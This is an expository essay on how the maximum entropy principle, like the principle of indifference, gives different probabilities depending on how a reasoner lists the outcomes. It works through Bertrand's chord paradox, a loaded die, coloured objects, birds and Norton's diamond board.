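# Bertrand's paradox in maximum entropy inference: how the choice of sample space changes the inferred distribution

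## Equal probabilities, entropy and Bertrand's chords

The maximum entropy principle, or MaxEnt, is a rule for assigning probabilities when a reasoner knows something about a distribution, such as its average, but not enough to determine it completely. Under MaxEnt, the reasoner adopts whichever distribution fits the known facts and has the greatest entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible outcomes. The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957. Objective Bayesians, who hold that evidence wholly or largely determines which degrees of belief are rational, have defended it as a replacement for an older and simpler rule, the principle of indifference.

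A standing objection to MaxEnt is that its result depends on how the reasoner lists the possible outcomes. Two people with the same information can list the outcomes differently, apply MaxEnt correctly, and get incompatible probabilities. The model for this objection is a puzzle about the chords of a circle, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889 as a challenge to the principle of indifference.

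### Lists of outcomes

A sample space is a list of outcomes, exactly one of which happens. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace lists four outcomes for two throws of a coin: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. Each entry on the list is a cell. Someone who cares only about the number of heads can use three cells: no heads, one head and two heads. The cell "one head" combines heads-tails and tails-heads. Moving from the four cells to the three is called coarse-graining, and moving back is called refinement. Refinement has no natural stopping point, since one could also record which face of the coin was up before each throw.

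We can calculate probabilities for the three cells from those for the four by adding. Calculating the four from the three requires more information, because the probability of "one head" doesn't determine the probability of each order.

The mathematical theory of probability does not supply initial probabilities, as Shackel (2007) points out in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. Mathematicians use it to work out what follows from probabilities they already have. Laplace started from a set of "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which we are equally undecided. The probability of an event is then the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of cases. Two throws of a coin have four equally possible results, and three of them include at least one head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4.

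The principle of indifference, which owes its present name to Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), assigns equal probability to alternatives when we know of no reason to favour one over another. The resulting probabilities can depend on how we list the alternatives. For two coin tosses, treating no heads, one head and two heads as equally probable gives a 2/3 chance of at least one head, while treating the four possible sequences as equally probable gives 3/4. Laplace guarded against this problem by requiring the cases to be equally possible before anyone counted them, and he called the assessment of their possibilities "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance". The assessment is easy for coins, and hardly anyone would defend 2/3.

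A harder example, which Keynes took from the German philosopher Johannes von Kries, involves two cards from different packs lying face down on a table. Someone turns one over and it is black, and the problem is to find the probability that the other is black too. If the four arrangements (black-black, black-red, red-black, red-red) were equally probable at the start, the answer is 1/2. If instead the three possibilities "both black", "both red" and "one of each" were equally probable, the answer is 2/3. This is because a black pair always shows black when someone turns over a card, while a mixed pair does so only half the time, so seeing black makes "both black" twice as probable as "one of each". Keynes thought 1/2 was the natural answer, but he noted that starting from four equally probable arrangements was relatively unpopular with writers on the subject. The textbook theory started from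 the three possibilities, and it treated an urn with black and white balls in unknown proportion the same way. Keynes preferred to start from the individual arrangements in both cases, but he did not think the principle alone could justify this preference.

Keynes also pointed out that applying the principle depends on a judgment about relevance. Any two alternatives differ in some respect, or they would be one alternative, so we must already have decided that the difference is irrelevant. When a person draws balls from an urn by hand, the difference between black and white seems irrelevant to the draw. It would matter if the black balls were iron, the white ones tin, and the person drew with a magnet. Keynes concluded that having no ground for discriminating between two propositions is necessary for giving them equal probability, but apparently not sufficient.

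### Three answers to one question

Bertrand's problem has infinitely many cases. Draw a chord of a circle at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? (Bertrand himself asked for the probability that it is shorter, and Keynes kept his wording. Later writers have mostly asked about longer chords, which turns each answer into one minus the original.)

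In a circle of radius R, each side of the inscribed equilateral triangle lies at distance R/2 from the centre. Chords get longer as they get closer to the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when its distance from the centre is less than R/2. There are at least three ways to apply the principle of indifference.

In the *random endpoints* method, we fix one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that one of its corners sits there. The three corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than the triangle's side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite the fixed corner. If that end is equally likely to be at any point on the circumference, the probability is 1/3.

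One way to choose a random chord is to fix a radius, pick a point on it with every point equally likely, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle when the point is on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

*A random midpoint.* Every chord other than a diameter is determined by its midpoint. The chord is longer than the side when its midpoint falls within the concentric circle of radius R/2. That circle has a quarter of the disc's area, so if the midpoint is equally likely to fall in any regions of equal area, the probability is 1/4.

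Each method correctly applies a uniform distribution, but to a different quantity. The probability that the chord lies within a distance x of the centre is x/R under the radius method, (x/R)² under the midpoint method, and (2/π) arcsin(x/R) under the endpoint method. Setting x = R/2 gives the earlier answers of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/3. A uniform distribution over the distance makes small values of its square more likely than large ones. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2019) shows that a suitable mapping from the chords to the numbers between 0 and 1 can give any probability for a longer chord.

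Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. He thought that an instruction to choose at random among infinitely many cases was too thin to determine an answer, and that the principle of indifference had no business with such cases. Most later authors went further. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, complained that works on probability theory had almost universally treated the chords as a reason to reject the principle altogether, and often as a reason to base probabilities only on observed frequencies. Of the ten authors whose views he collected, only Émile Borel preferred one of the answers, and Borel gave no proof. (Jaynes himself argued for 1/2, on grounds of symmetry.)

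Shackel distinguishes two senses in which Bertrand's question could be ill-posed, and they have different consequences for the principle of indifference. The question may be so vague or incomplete that it covers several distinct problems. A defender of the principle could then answer each problem separately, and nothing would be wrong with the principle. Or the question may be definite but have no unique answer. The principle would then fail, because it is supposed to give an answer whenever we are equally ignorant of the alternatives. Shackel argues for the second reading, although the first has obvious appeal because anyone who builds a machine for drawing chords has to choose a method.

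### Entropy

Jaynes's rule starts from a formula that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, in his mathematical theory of communication. For a distribution that gives the n cells of a sample space the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the Shannon entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a cell with probability zero contributes nothing. A fair coin has two cells with probability 1/2 each. Its entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, or about 0.693. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1). The first term comes to about 0.095 and the second to about 0.230, for a total of 0.325. A coin that always lands heads has entropy zero.

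The figures match the common-sense ranking, in which we are most unsure about the fair coin, less unsure about the biased one, and not at all unsure about the last. Shackel and Rowbottom list some platitudes that a measure of uncertainty ought to respect. Uncertainty vanishes when only one event has any chance of happening, it is greatest when the possibilities are equally likely, and adding an impossible event to the list doesn't change it. The mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin proved that Shannon's formula meets axioms that capture these platitudes. This is decent support for reading entropy as uncertainty, but it leaves open which list of cells the formula should take as its input.

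### Jaynes's rule

In MaxEnt, a constraint is a known fact about the distribution, usually the expected value of some function of the outcome. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, required the information to be "testable", meaning that for any proposed distribution there is a procedure for determining whether it agrees with the information. "The average was 4.5" is testable. Jaynes's example of information that is not testable is that a certain Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100. This may well be relevant if we respect Jones's judgment, but nobody knows how to check a distribution against it.

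Usually many distributions satisfy the constraints. Jaynes's rule is to adopt the one with the greatest entropy, because it is "maximally non-committal with regard to missing information" (Jaynes 1957, quoted by Shackel and Rowbottom). The idea is that bias means being more certain than one's information warrants. A reasoner who picks a distribution with less than the maximum entropy the constraints allow has narrowed the possibilities without evidence for doing so.

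Jaynes's basic requirement in 1968 was that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities, which he called "psychologically impossible to quarrel with". He was arguing against the "personalistic" school of the statistician Leonard Savage, which allowed two reasonable people to start from different probabilities even when they knew the same things. Jaynes thought that such freedom belonged to psychology and had no place in applied statistics. So if MaxEnt gave different answers to people with the same information, it would fail its inventor's own standard.

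What happens when there are no constraints at all, apart from the fact that probabilities sum to one? The answer is that the greatest entropy belongs to the uniform distribution, which gives each of the n cells probability 1/n. The proof needs only the fact that ln y ≤ y − 1 for every positive number y, with equality only at y = 1. Since the probabilities sum to one, the difference between the entropy of any distribution and ln n is

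H − ln n = Σ pᵢ ln(1/(n pᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the cells with positive probability. Put y = 1/(n pᵢ) in the inequality. Each term is then at most pᵢ(1/(n pᵢ) − 1), which is 1/n − pᵢ. There are at most n such terms and the pᵢ sum to one, so the total is at most zero. Hence H is never greater than ln n. It equals ln n only if every pᵢ is 1/n, and this is the uniform distribution.

So a reasoner who knows nothing beyond the list of cells, and who follows MaxEnt, will give every cell the same probability. The principle of indifference gives the same result, and MaxEnt contains it as a special case. The proof concerns what one may call uniform-measure MaxEnt, in which every cell has the same weight before the constraints come in. (There are versions with unequal weights.)

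### A die with an average of 4.5

MaxEnt goes beyond the principle of indifference when we have some information about the outcomes. In Jaynes's standard example, which the online notes of the Predictive Science Lab reproduce, someone has tossed a die many times, and we learn only that the average number of spots was 4.5. A fair die would average about 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

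The principle of indifference can't be used here, because equal probabilities would give an average of 3.5. Many other distributions have the right average, such as one that gives probability 1/4 to each of the faces 3, 4, 5 and 6, and zero to 1 and 2. This distribution fits the information, but it rules out two faces that are still possible given that information.

To find the MaxEnt distribution we maximise H while we hold the sum of the probabilities at 1 and the average at 4.5. The usual method (Lagrange multipliers) is to add to H a multiple μ of the sum and a multiple λ of the average, and then to set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

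−ln p(x) − 1 + μ + λx = 0.

Rearranging gives p(x) = exp(λx)/Z, where Z makes the six probabilities sum to one. Each face is therefore exp(λ) times as probable as the one before it. If this factor were 1, the die would be fair. A factor of about 1.449 (λ ≈ 0.371) raises the average to 4.5.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint: uniform | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 3.5 | 1.792 |
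| Faces 3 to 6 only | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 4.5 | 1.386 |
| MaxEnt with average 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 4.5 | 1.614 |

The MaxEnt solution necessarily favours the high faces, but it gives all six a nonzero probability and has higher entropy than the alternative in the second row.

The same method works for any number of averages, and the solution is always an exponential of a weighted sum of the functions whose averages we know. Jaynes applied it to an impurity atom that may sit at any of n sites in a crystal, where X-ray experiments have shown a moderate preference for some sites. The cosine of an angle that depends on the site had averaged 0.3. Given this average, MaxEnt yields an expected value of 0.48 for the squared sine of the angle, compared with 0.50 for a uniform distribution over the sites. Jaynes took the small shift as a sign that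 the method was working well, since weak evidence should not change our estimates much.

In both examples the list of cells was given in the problem. A die has six faces and the atom has n sites, and there is little reason to list them differently. In other problems the reasoner may have to choose the list, and Bertrand's paradox can then arise.

### Two uses of a name

"Bertrand's paradox" now has two meanings. The narrow one refers to the chords and their conflicting probabilities. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, a paper that dates from 2000, uses the name more broadly, for the fact that MaxEnt can give different results when people describe the same situation in different ways. Philosophers also call this representation dependence, and it can occur without a circle and with only finitely many cases.

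The proof for the unconstrained case suggests that MaxEnt must inherit the difficulty in some form, since a rule that agrees with the principle of indifference on every finite list will also agree with it when two lists conflict. The chords need a separate argument because they form a continuum, whereas Shannon's formula is a sum over separate cells. Shackel and Rowbottom observe that even Jaynes, in his paper on the chords, never calculated an entropy, and they conclude from their own analysis that MaxEnt does not single out one probability for a longer chord. Bertrand blamed the paradox on the infinite number of cases. If he was right, MaxEnt should be safe to use on a short finite list, perhaps with a constraint or two. But the proof uses only the fact that each cell is one of n entries on a list. The remaining questions are whether two people with the same information can disagree about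 as few as three outcomes, and whether a constraint such as the die's average would remove the disagreement.

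## Three outcomes, two outcomes and the six-sided die

The choice of sample space can change the inferred probabilities even when there are only three outcomes. In an example by Grünwald, exactly one of the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 happens, and there are no constraints. Mr X distinguishes all three, so he uses uniform-measure MaxEnt and gives each of them probability 1/3. Mrs Y distinguishes only "1" from "2 or 3", so she gives each of her two cells probability 1/2. Outcome 1 therefore gets probability 1/3 from Mr X and 1/2 from Mrs Y, although it is a single cell in both sample spaces.

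Distributions on different lists can be consistent with each other. If Mr X had given outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, Mrs Y could have got her own figures by adding his last two. Grünwald calls two distributions compatible when we can get both by summing a single distribution on a common refinement. No single distribution can yield Mr X's and Mrs Y's actual figures, because it would have to give outcome 1 a probability of both 1/3 and 1/2. Splitting outcome 1 into finer cells doesn't help, because the probabilities of those cells still have only one sum.

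Each can also accuse the other of claiming too much, because each one's distribution has less than the maximum entropy on the other's list. On Mrs Y's list, Mr X's probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, with an entropy of 0.637, compared with 0.693 for equal probabilities. Mrs Y has not divided her 1/2 between outcomes 2 and 3, but even if she divides it equally, the entropy of her distribution on Mr X's list is 1.040, compared with 1.099 for his own.

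### Coarse lists against one another

Mrs Y's answer depends on which outcomes she merged, not only on her list being coarser than Mr X's. She merged outcomes 2 and 3 and gave outcome 1 a probability of 1/2. Someone who merged 1 and 3 would give 1/2 to outcome 2, and someone who merged 1 and 2 would give 1/2 to outcome 3. The three outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities should sum to one, but these sum to 3/2.

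Any two of these coarse distributions are compatible, but together they rule out the remaining outcome. If outcomes 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2, outcome 3 has probability 0, even though there is no evidence against it.

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes illustrates the same conflict with a book whose colour we don't know. We have no reason to prefer "this book is red" to its denial, so each gets 1/2. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" also get 1/2 each, which makes three exclusive alternatives "all as likely as not". In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton adds the three probabilities to get 3/2 and notes that this is only a lower limit, since the book may have some other colour.

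Keynes expected a defender of the principle of indifference to reply that we know a thing can't have two colours at once, and that this knowledge is relevant evidence. He answered that it is evidence about colours, not about this book, and that a principle that applied only to people who knew nothing even about colours would have hardly any practical use. He also showed that the problem can arise without exclusive alternatives. If we know nothing about an object and give probability 1/2 to "it is red" and 1/2 to "it is a red book", then the object is certain to be a book if it is red.

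### The die

The principle of indifference gives rolling a six on a die probability 1/6 if we list the six faces, and 1/2 if we list only "six" and "not six". *Failed Counterexamples To The Principle Of Indifference* quotes a version by Draper, in which a person has no more reason to expect any one face than another, and also no more reason to expect a six than to expect something else. The principle then requires both values.

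A list can also mix levels of detail. Someone interested in the even numbers might write down "odd", 2, 4 and 6. Uniform-measure MaxEnt gives each cell 1/4, so an odd number has probability 1/4 instead of the 1/2 it has on the list of faces, because the cell "odd" groups three faces but counts only once. Some regroupings are harmless. On the list "odd" and "even", an odd number still gets 1/2 because each cell groups three faces.

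Few people would accept 1/2 as the probability of rolling a six. The faces of a die are symmetrical, and Grünwald takes this as a reason to list each face as exactly one outcome. He considers MaxEnt's dependence on the list of outcomes a problem only when there is no natural list to use. The die is therefore a weak argument against MaxEnt, though it is useful for checking the arithmetic.

But the natural list depends on knowing how the outcome came about. Norton describes two coins on display, with no information about how they got there. If someone had tossed them fairly, we would use four cells and give each 1/4. But if they were rare coins in a collector's case, and the collector wanted visitors to see both sides, one head and one tail would be very likely. Neither the four-cell list nor the list "no heads, one head, two heads" would then give anything like the right answer. Norton does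 not think this refutes the principle of indifference, but it does mean that we can't use the four equal cells from coin tossing without some reason to think the coins behave like tossed ones.

Two reasoners who apply the same constraint can still disagree. For the die with an average of 4.5, MaxEnt on the six faces gives a six a probability of 0.347. A second reasoner might also record, only when a six comes up, whether its two rows of spots lie more nearly along the table or across it. Her list then has seven cells, two of which count as 6 in the average. She knows the same average and uses the same method, so the probability of each cell is again proportional to exp(λx), where x is the number of spots. With two cells at x = 6, a smaller factor exp(λ) is enough to raise the average to 4.5, about 1.236 instead of 1.449. Her two cells for a six have a total probability of 0.420.

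The average narrows the range of distributions, but the choice among them still depends on the list of outcomes. The two reasoners would agree on the probability of a six if the constraint had specified it directly.

### The k/n rule

When there are no constraints, each of the n cells in a list gets probability 1/n, so an event that comprises k cells gets k/n. This is Laplace's ratio of favourable cases to all cases. Abraham de Moivre had given much the same definition in 1718, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.

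An event is undecided if the known facts neither guarantee it nor rule it out. With a suitable list, an undecided event can have any rational probability strictly between 0 and 1. To get a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers with a < b, we split the event into a cells and its alternative into b − a, so the event has a of the b cells.

For example, we can give a six a probability of 5/7. We merge the other faces into two cells, "1, 2 or 3" and "4 or 5", and split the six into five cells according to which of five regions of the table the die comes to rest in. To get 99/100, we split the six into 99 cells in the same way and merge the other faces into one. We cannot get 0 or 1, because the event and its alternative each need at least one cell. We cannot get irrational values either, but we can get as close to them as we like.

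Nobody would use the list with 99 regions in earnest, and a defender of MaxEnt can fairly call it rigged, but it shows how much the inferred probability depends on the list. Until someone settles the list, maximising entropy without constraints doesn't rule out any rational number between 0 and 1 as the probability of an undecided event. Fine (1973, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) made a related point. If we are truly ignorant about some alternatives, we are also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, but the principle of indifference gives different probabilities in each case.

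### Colours

In computer science, the list often comes from a choice of vocabulary. The designer of a reasoning program picks some basic propositions, and each cell, or state, is a possible combination of true and false values for them. One proposition gives two states, two give four, and three give eight, unless some combinations are impossible.

Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, ask for the probability that an object is colourful when we have no information about it. If "colourful" is the only proposition, there are two states, and MaxEnt gives a probability of 1/2. Suppose instead that the propositions are "red", "blue" and "green", and that "colourful" means that at least one of them is true. An object may have several of these colours or none, so there are eight states. The object is colourful in seven of them, so MaxEnt gives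 a probability of 7/8.

Halpern and Koller also use a space with four exclusive states: red, blue, green and colourless. Equal probabilities give 1/4 to each, so the object is colourful with probability 3/4. The probability that it is red also changes, from 1/2 with the eight states, where "red" is true in half of them, to 1/4.

The gap between 1/2 and 7/8 is stronger evidence against MaxEnt than the gap between 3/4 and 7/8. A person who uses the four exclusive states instead of the eight assumes that nothing is both red and blue. This is a substantive assumption, and some flags are counterexamples, so the difference between 3/4 and 7/8 isn't a problem for MaxEnt. The difference between 1/2 and 7/8 is harder to justify, because if "colourful" is merely short for "red, blue or green", the longer vocabulary adds no fact about the object. With either vocabulary, logic alone implies only that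 the probability lies between 0 and 1.

Adding colour words widens the gap. With m independent colour propositions, the object is colourful in every state but one, so its probability of being colourful is 1 − 1/2ᵐ. A paint dealer with words for ten colours would be 99.9% sure that an unseen object was colourful.

Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, gives a smaller example and adds a constraint. We learn only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. MaxEnt gives 1/2 if the only proposition is "there is life on Mars". If the propositions are instead "there is plant life" and "there is animal life", three of the four states contain life, so the answer is 3/4. Both figures are below 0.9, so the constraint makes no difference. A limit below 3/4 would narrow the gap. At 0.6 the answers would be 0.5 and 0.6, and at any limit of 0.5 or less both would equal the limit.

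### Flying birds

In Halpern and Koller's other example, both vocabularies can express the constraint exactly. We learn that half of all birds fly, and we want the probability that some object, about which we know nothing else, is a bird.

One vocabulary has the propositions "bird" and "fly", which give four states: a bird that flies, a bird that doesn't, a non-bird that flies, and a non-bird that doesn't. Equal probabilities already satisfy the constraint, because they make the two bird states equally probable. So MaxEnt assigns 1/4 to each state, and the probability of a bird is 1/2.

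The alternative is to use "bird" and "flying-bird". These would also give four states, but the meaning of the words rules out a flying-bird that is not a bird. The three remaining states are a flying bird, a bird that doesn't fly, and a thing that is not a bird. Equal probabilities again satisfy the constraint, and now the probability of a bird is 2/3. Halpern and Koller concede that "bird" and "fly" may look more natural, but they consider both vocabularies adequate for what we have learned.

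| Event | States on the list | States with the event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | colourful; not colourful | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Colourful | red; blue; green; colourless | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| Colourful | no colour; red only; blue only; green only; red and blue; red and green; blue and green; all three | 7 of 8 | 7/8 |
| Bird | flying bird; non-flying bird; flying non-bird; non-flying non-bird | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
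| Bird | flying bird; non-flying bird; non-bird | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |

One might suspect that the example depends on the convenient figure of one half, which leaves the uniform distribution alone. It doesn't. Suppose instead that 90% of birds fly, and write b for the probability of a bird. The entropy of the whole distribution has three parts: the entropy of the split between birds and non-birds, plus b times the entropy among birds, plus (1 − b) times the entropy among non-birds. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

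b/(1 − b) = exp(entropy among birds − entropy among non-birds).

The entropy among birds is 0.325, the same as for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. With "bird" and "fly", non-birds fall into two equally probable states and have entropy 0.693, so b is about 0.41. With "bird" and "flying-bird", all non-birds share one state and have entropy zero, so b is about 0.58. The constraint now changes both distributions, and they still disagree. (Both figures are also lower than before, although we have learned nothing about how common birds are.)

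### Do both lists express the same information?

Nobody disputes these calculations, but by Jaynes's own standard they count against MaxEnt only if the two reasoners in each example have the same information.

Mrs Y can distinguish only two cases, and if she doesn't know that one of them covers two outcomes, Mr X knows something she doesn't. Some people see no problem in the example for roughly this reason. They hold that the two agents face different "experimental situations", and Grünwald replies by asking what counts as an experimental situation. We can also repair the example by supposing that Mrs Y knows about all three outcomes and merges two of them only because she has no use for the difference. She and Mr X then know the same facts and differ in what they write down.

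In an example from Keynes, we want to know where a certain man lives, but we know nothing about the areas or populations of countries. We judge him as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, in Ireland as in France, and in the British Isles as in France. These three judgments are inconsistent, since the first two make the British Isles twice as likely as France. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) treats France, Ireland and Great Britain as the only possibilities. France then has probability 1/3 on the list of three and 1/2 on the list "France, British Isles". Mr X and Mrs Y have the same two figures, but here one person can consider both lists.

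Keynes thought it irrelevant that the British Isles have two parts. He found it implausible that the number of subdivisions whose names we happen to know could be evidence about where someone lives, when we don't know their sizes. He saw the difficulty as perfectly general. If we can't discriminate between a, b, c and d, we may equally be unable to discriminate between "a or b", c and d.

Halpern and Koller give a formal test for whether a change of vocabulary adds information. They call a translation faithful if a conclusion follows logically from some premises exactly when the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" passes this test, and so does the translation between the two bird vocabularies once we exclude the impossible state. If information is what determines which conclusions follow logically, these changes of vocabulary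 add no information.

Defenders of MaxEnt can say that this leaves out relevant information. Jaeger reports that the mathematicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská argued that the choice between one proposition and two is itself such information and may properly influence our inferences. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Paris (2014) makes a related complaint about examples in which a critic describes a problem without some piece of knowledge, then uses that knowledge to ridicule the answer. His main target is Teddy Seidenfeld's list of 14 views of a die. Norton has little sympathy for such defences, but he admits that most of the usual examples share a weakness, because a list of three differs intrinsically from a list of two. That difference might give some reason to apply indifference to one and not the other, although he finds this far-fetched.

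Norton's teaching notes have a finite example without this weakness. A board has 13 squares arranged in a diamond, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares and columns of the same lengths. Someone has chosen a square, and we don't know how. If we take the five rows as the outcomes, each gets a probability of 1/5. The top and bottom rows have one square each, so those two squares get 1/5 apiece. Both are in the central column, which must therefore have a probability of at least 2/5. But if we take the five columns as the outcomes, the central column gets 1/5.

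Both lists have five cells, and neither is a coarse-graining of the other. A quarter turn of the board exchanges them, so the rows don't seem to contain any information that the columns lack. A defender of MaxEnt can still give up both lists and use the 13 squares, which gives the central column a probability of 5/13. This treats rows and columns alike and is probably the best answer available for the board as described. But it assumes that the squares are the right units, and someone could count the central square as four smaller ones without changing the board.

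## Why splitting or merging outcomes changes the answer

If we count the central square of Norton's board as four smaller ones, the board has 16 squares, eight of them in the central column, and the column's probability rises from 5/13 to 1/2. With no constraints, these probabilities come from just counting squares. Splitting one face of the die with an average of 4.5 also changed the answer, even though its probabilities were not simple ratios. Both effects come from the same property of Shannon's formula.

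### The entropy inside a cell

Take a coarse list, and a finer list that divides each cell j of the coarse one into nⱼ outcomes. Write Pⱼ for the probability of cell j, and qᵢⱼ for the share of that probability that goes to outcome i inside the cell. The shares in each cell sum to one, and each fine outcome has the probability Pⱼqᵢⱼ. The logarithm of this product is ln Pⱼ + ln qᵢⱼ, so the entropy of the fine distribution falls into two parts:

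H(fine) = H(coarse) + Σ PⱼHⱼ,

where Hⱼ is the entropy of the shares inside cell j. This is the grouping identity. We can think of it as finding out the result in two steps. We learn which cell it is in, and then which outcome within the cell. The uncertainty left for the later step depends on the cell, so we average it over the cells.

Mr X's distribution, for example, has an entropy of 1.099 on his own list and 0.637 on Mrs Y's. The difference comes from her cell "2 or 3", which has a probability of 2/3 under his distribution. The cell contains two equally probable outcomes, so the entropy within it is 0.693. Two thirds of 0.693 is 0.462, which is the difference between 1.099 and 0.637.

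The identity explains why Mr X and Mrs Y disagree. Mrs Y maximises only the coarse entropy, which is greatest when her cells have probability 1/2 each. Mr X's total also includes the entropy inside "2 or 3", which contributes more as that cell becomes more probable. If he raises the cell's probability from 1/2 to 2/3, the coarse entropy falls by 0.057 but the inner part rises by 0.116, so his total rises. Beyond 2/3, the coarse entropy falls faster than the inner part rises, so his total falls.

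Measuring uncertainty in some other way would not avoid this in the unconstrained case. Any measure of spread that treats all cells alike and has a single maximum must have it at the uniform distribution, on every list, so Mr X would still get 1/3 and Mrs Y 1/2. Halpern and Koller prove more generally that the problem is not specific to maximum entropy. The grouping identity is also hard to give up, because it is one of the reasons for using Shannon's formula. Apart from the choice of unit, Shannon's formula is the only one that satisfies the identity, varies continuously with the probabilities, and gives a uniform distribution more entropy when there are more cells.

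### From outcomes to weights

Often the constraints do not distinguish between the outcomes inside a cell. When we split the six on the die, for example, both kinds of six still count as 6. The constraint then puts no limit on the shares inside the cell. MaxEnt makes them equal, and the inner entropy takes its greatest value, ln nⱼ. What remains is to choose the cell probabilities that maximise

Σ Pⱼ ln(1/Pⱼ) + Σ Pⱼ ln nⱼ = Σ Pⱼ ln(nⱼ/Pⱼ).

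This expression contains only the coarse cells and the numbers nⱼ. A person with the coarse list can therefore get the fine list's answers by weighting each cell by the number of outcomes in it, without knowing what those outcomes are.

To include a constraint, let φⱼ be the value in cell j of the function whose average we know. The method from the die example, with the same multipliers μ and λ, gives

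ln nⱼ − ln Pⱼ − 1 + μ + λφⱼ = 0,

and so Pⱼ = nⱼ exp(λφⱼ)/Z, where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. With no constraint, λ is zero and each cell gets its share of the total count, which is the k/n rule. A constraint multiplies each count by an exponential factor, but the count itself stays in the formula.

Suppose the possible outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, and we know that the expected value is 2. Outcomes 1 and 3 must then be equally probable, since otherwise the expected value would not be 2. Outcome 2 can have any probability from 0 to 1.

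| What we split | Weights of 1, 2, 3 | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Outcome 2 into two | 1, 2, 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Outcome 3 into two | 1, 1, 2 | 0.369 | 0.261 | 0.369 |
| Outcome 3 into four | 1, 1, 4 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Outcome 2 into two, outcome 3 into four | 1, 2, 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When we split outcome 3, outcome 1 becomes more probable too, although we have done nothing to it. The extra weight pulls probability towards 3, and the constraint allows this only if outcome 1 gains as much. Setting P(1) = P(3) in the weighted solution gives exp(λ) = √(n₁/n₃), and then

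P(2) = n₂/(n₂ + 2√(n₁n₃)).

With suitable splits we can bring this as close as we like to any number between 0 and 1. (The last row of the table, where two splits cancel out, is not a coincidence, and has an explanation below.)

The constraint is more restrictive for the die. The table shows the MaxEnt probabilities for an average roll of 4.5 when we keep the outcome six as one cell, split it into two, or split it into five.

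| Cells for the six | exp(λ) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.449 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 1.236 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.111 | 0.137 | 0.170 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

Splitting the six into two cells makes a one more probable as well as a six, because more weight on low faces has to offset the extra weight on six to keep the average at 4.5. If we split the six into five cells, the list has ten cells and their unweighted average is already 4.5. Equal probabilities then satisfy the constraint, so λ is zero and a six gets probability 1/2. With this list, an average of 4.5 gives no reason to favour high faces any further.

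We can generalise from the bottom row. Suppose a distribution satisfies the constraints and gives every cell a positive rational probability. We write the probabilities as fractions with a common denominator N and split each cell into as many parts as its numerator. Equal probabilities on the resulting N cells satisfy the constraints, so MaxEnt assigns them, and the original cells get back the probabilities we started with. For the die, we can therefore give a six any rational probability strictly between 0 and 0.7 by choosing how to list the outcomes. The probability can't be more than 0.7, because the average would then exceed 4.5 even if every other throw came up 1.

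### Entropy relative to a measure

The weights need not come from counting. Grünwald defines the entropy of a distribution P relative to a measure M as

H_M(P) = Σ P(x) ln(M(x)/P(x)),

where M gives each cell x a positive weight M(x). This is the underlying measure. If all the weights are 1, we have Shannon's formula and uniform-measure MaxEnt. If they are the counts nⱼ, we have the coarse version of MaxEnt on a finer list. In general, the solution under a constraint is proportional to M(x) exp(λφ(x)).

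Only the ratios between the weights matter. Multiplying all of them by a constant c adds ln c to the entropy of every distribution, so the same distribution comes out on top. We can therefore divide the weights by their total, W, to get a probability distribution Q, and then

H_M(P) = ln W − Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The sum on the right is the relative entropy of P with respect to Q, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. The inequality ln y ≤ y − 1 proves this, as it did for the uniform distribution. Maximising entropy relative to M therefore means finding the distribution that satisfies the constraints and has the smallest divergence from Q. If there are no constraints, that distribution is Q itself.

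In Jaynes's picture of MaxEnt, a reasoner spreads probability as evenly as the information allows. "Evenly" has to mean evenly relative to some weights, which don't appear in Shannon's formula because they are all set to 1.

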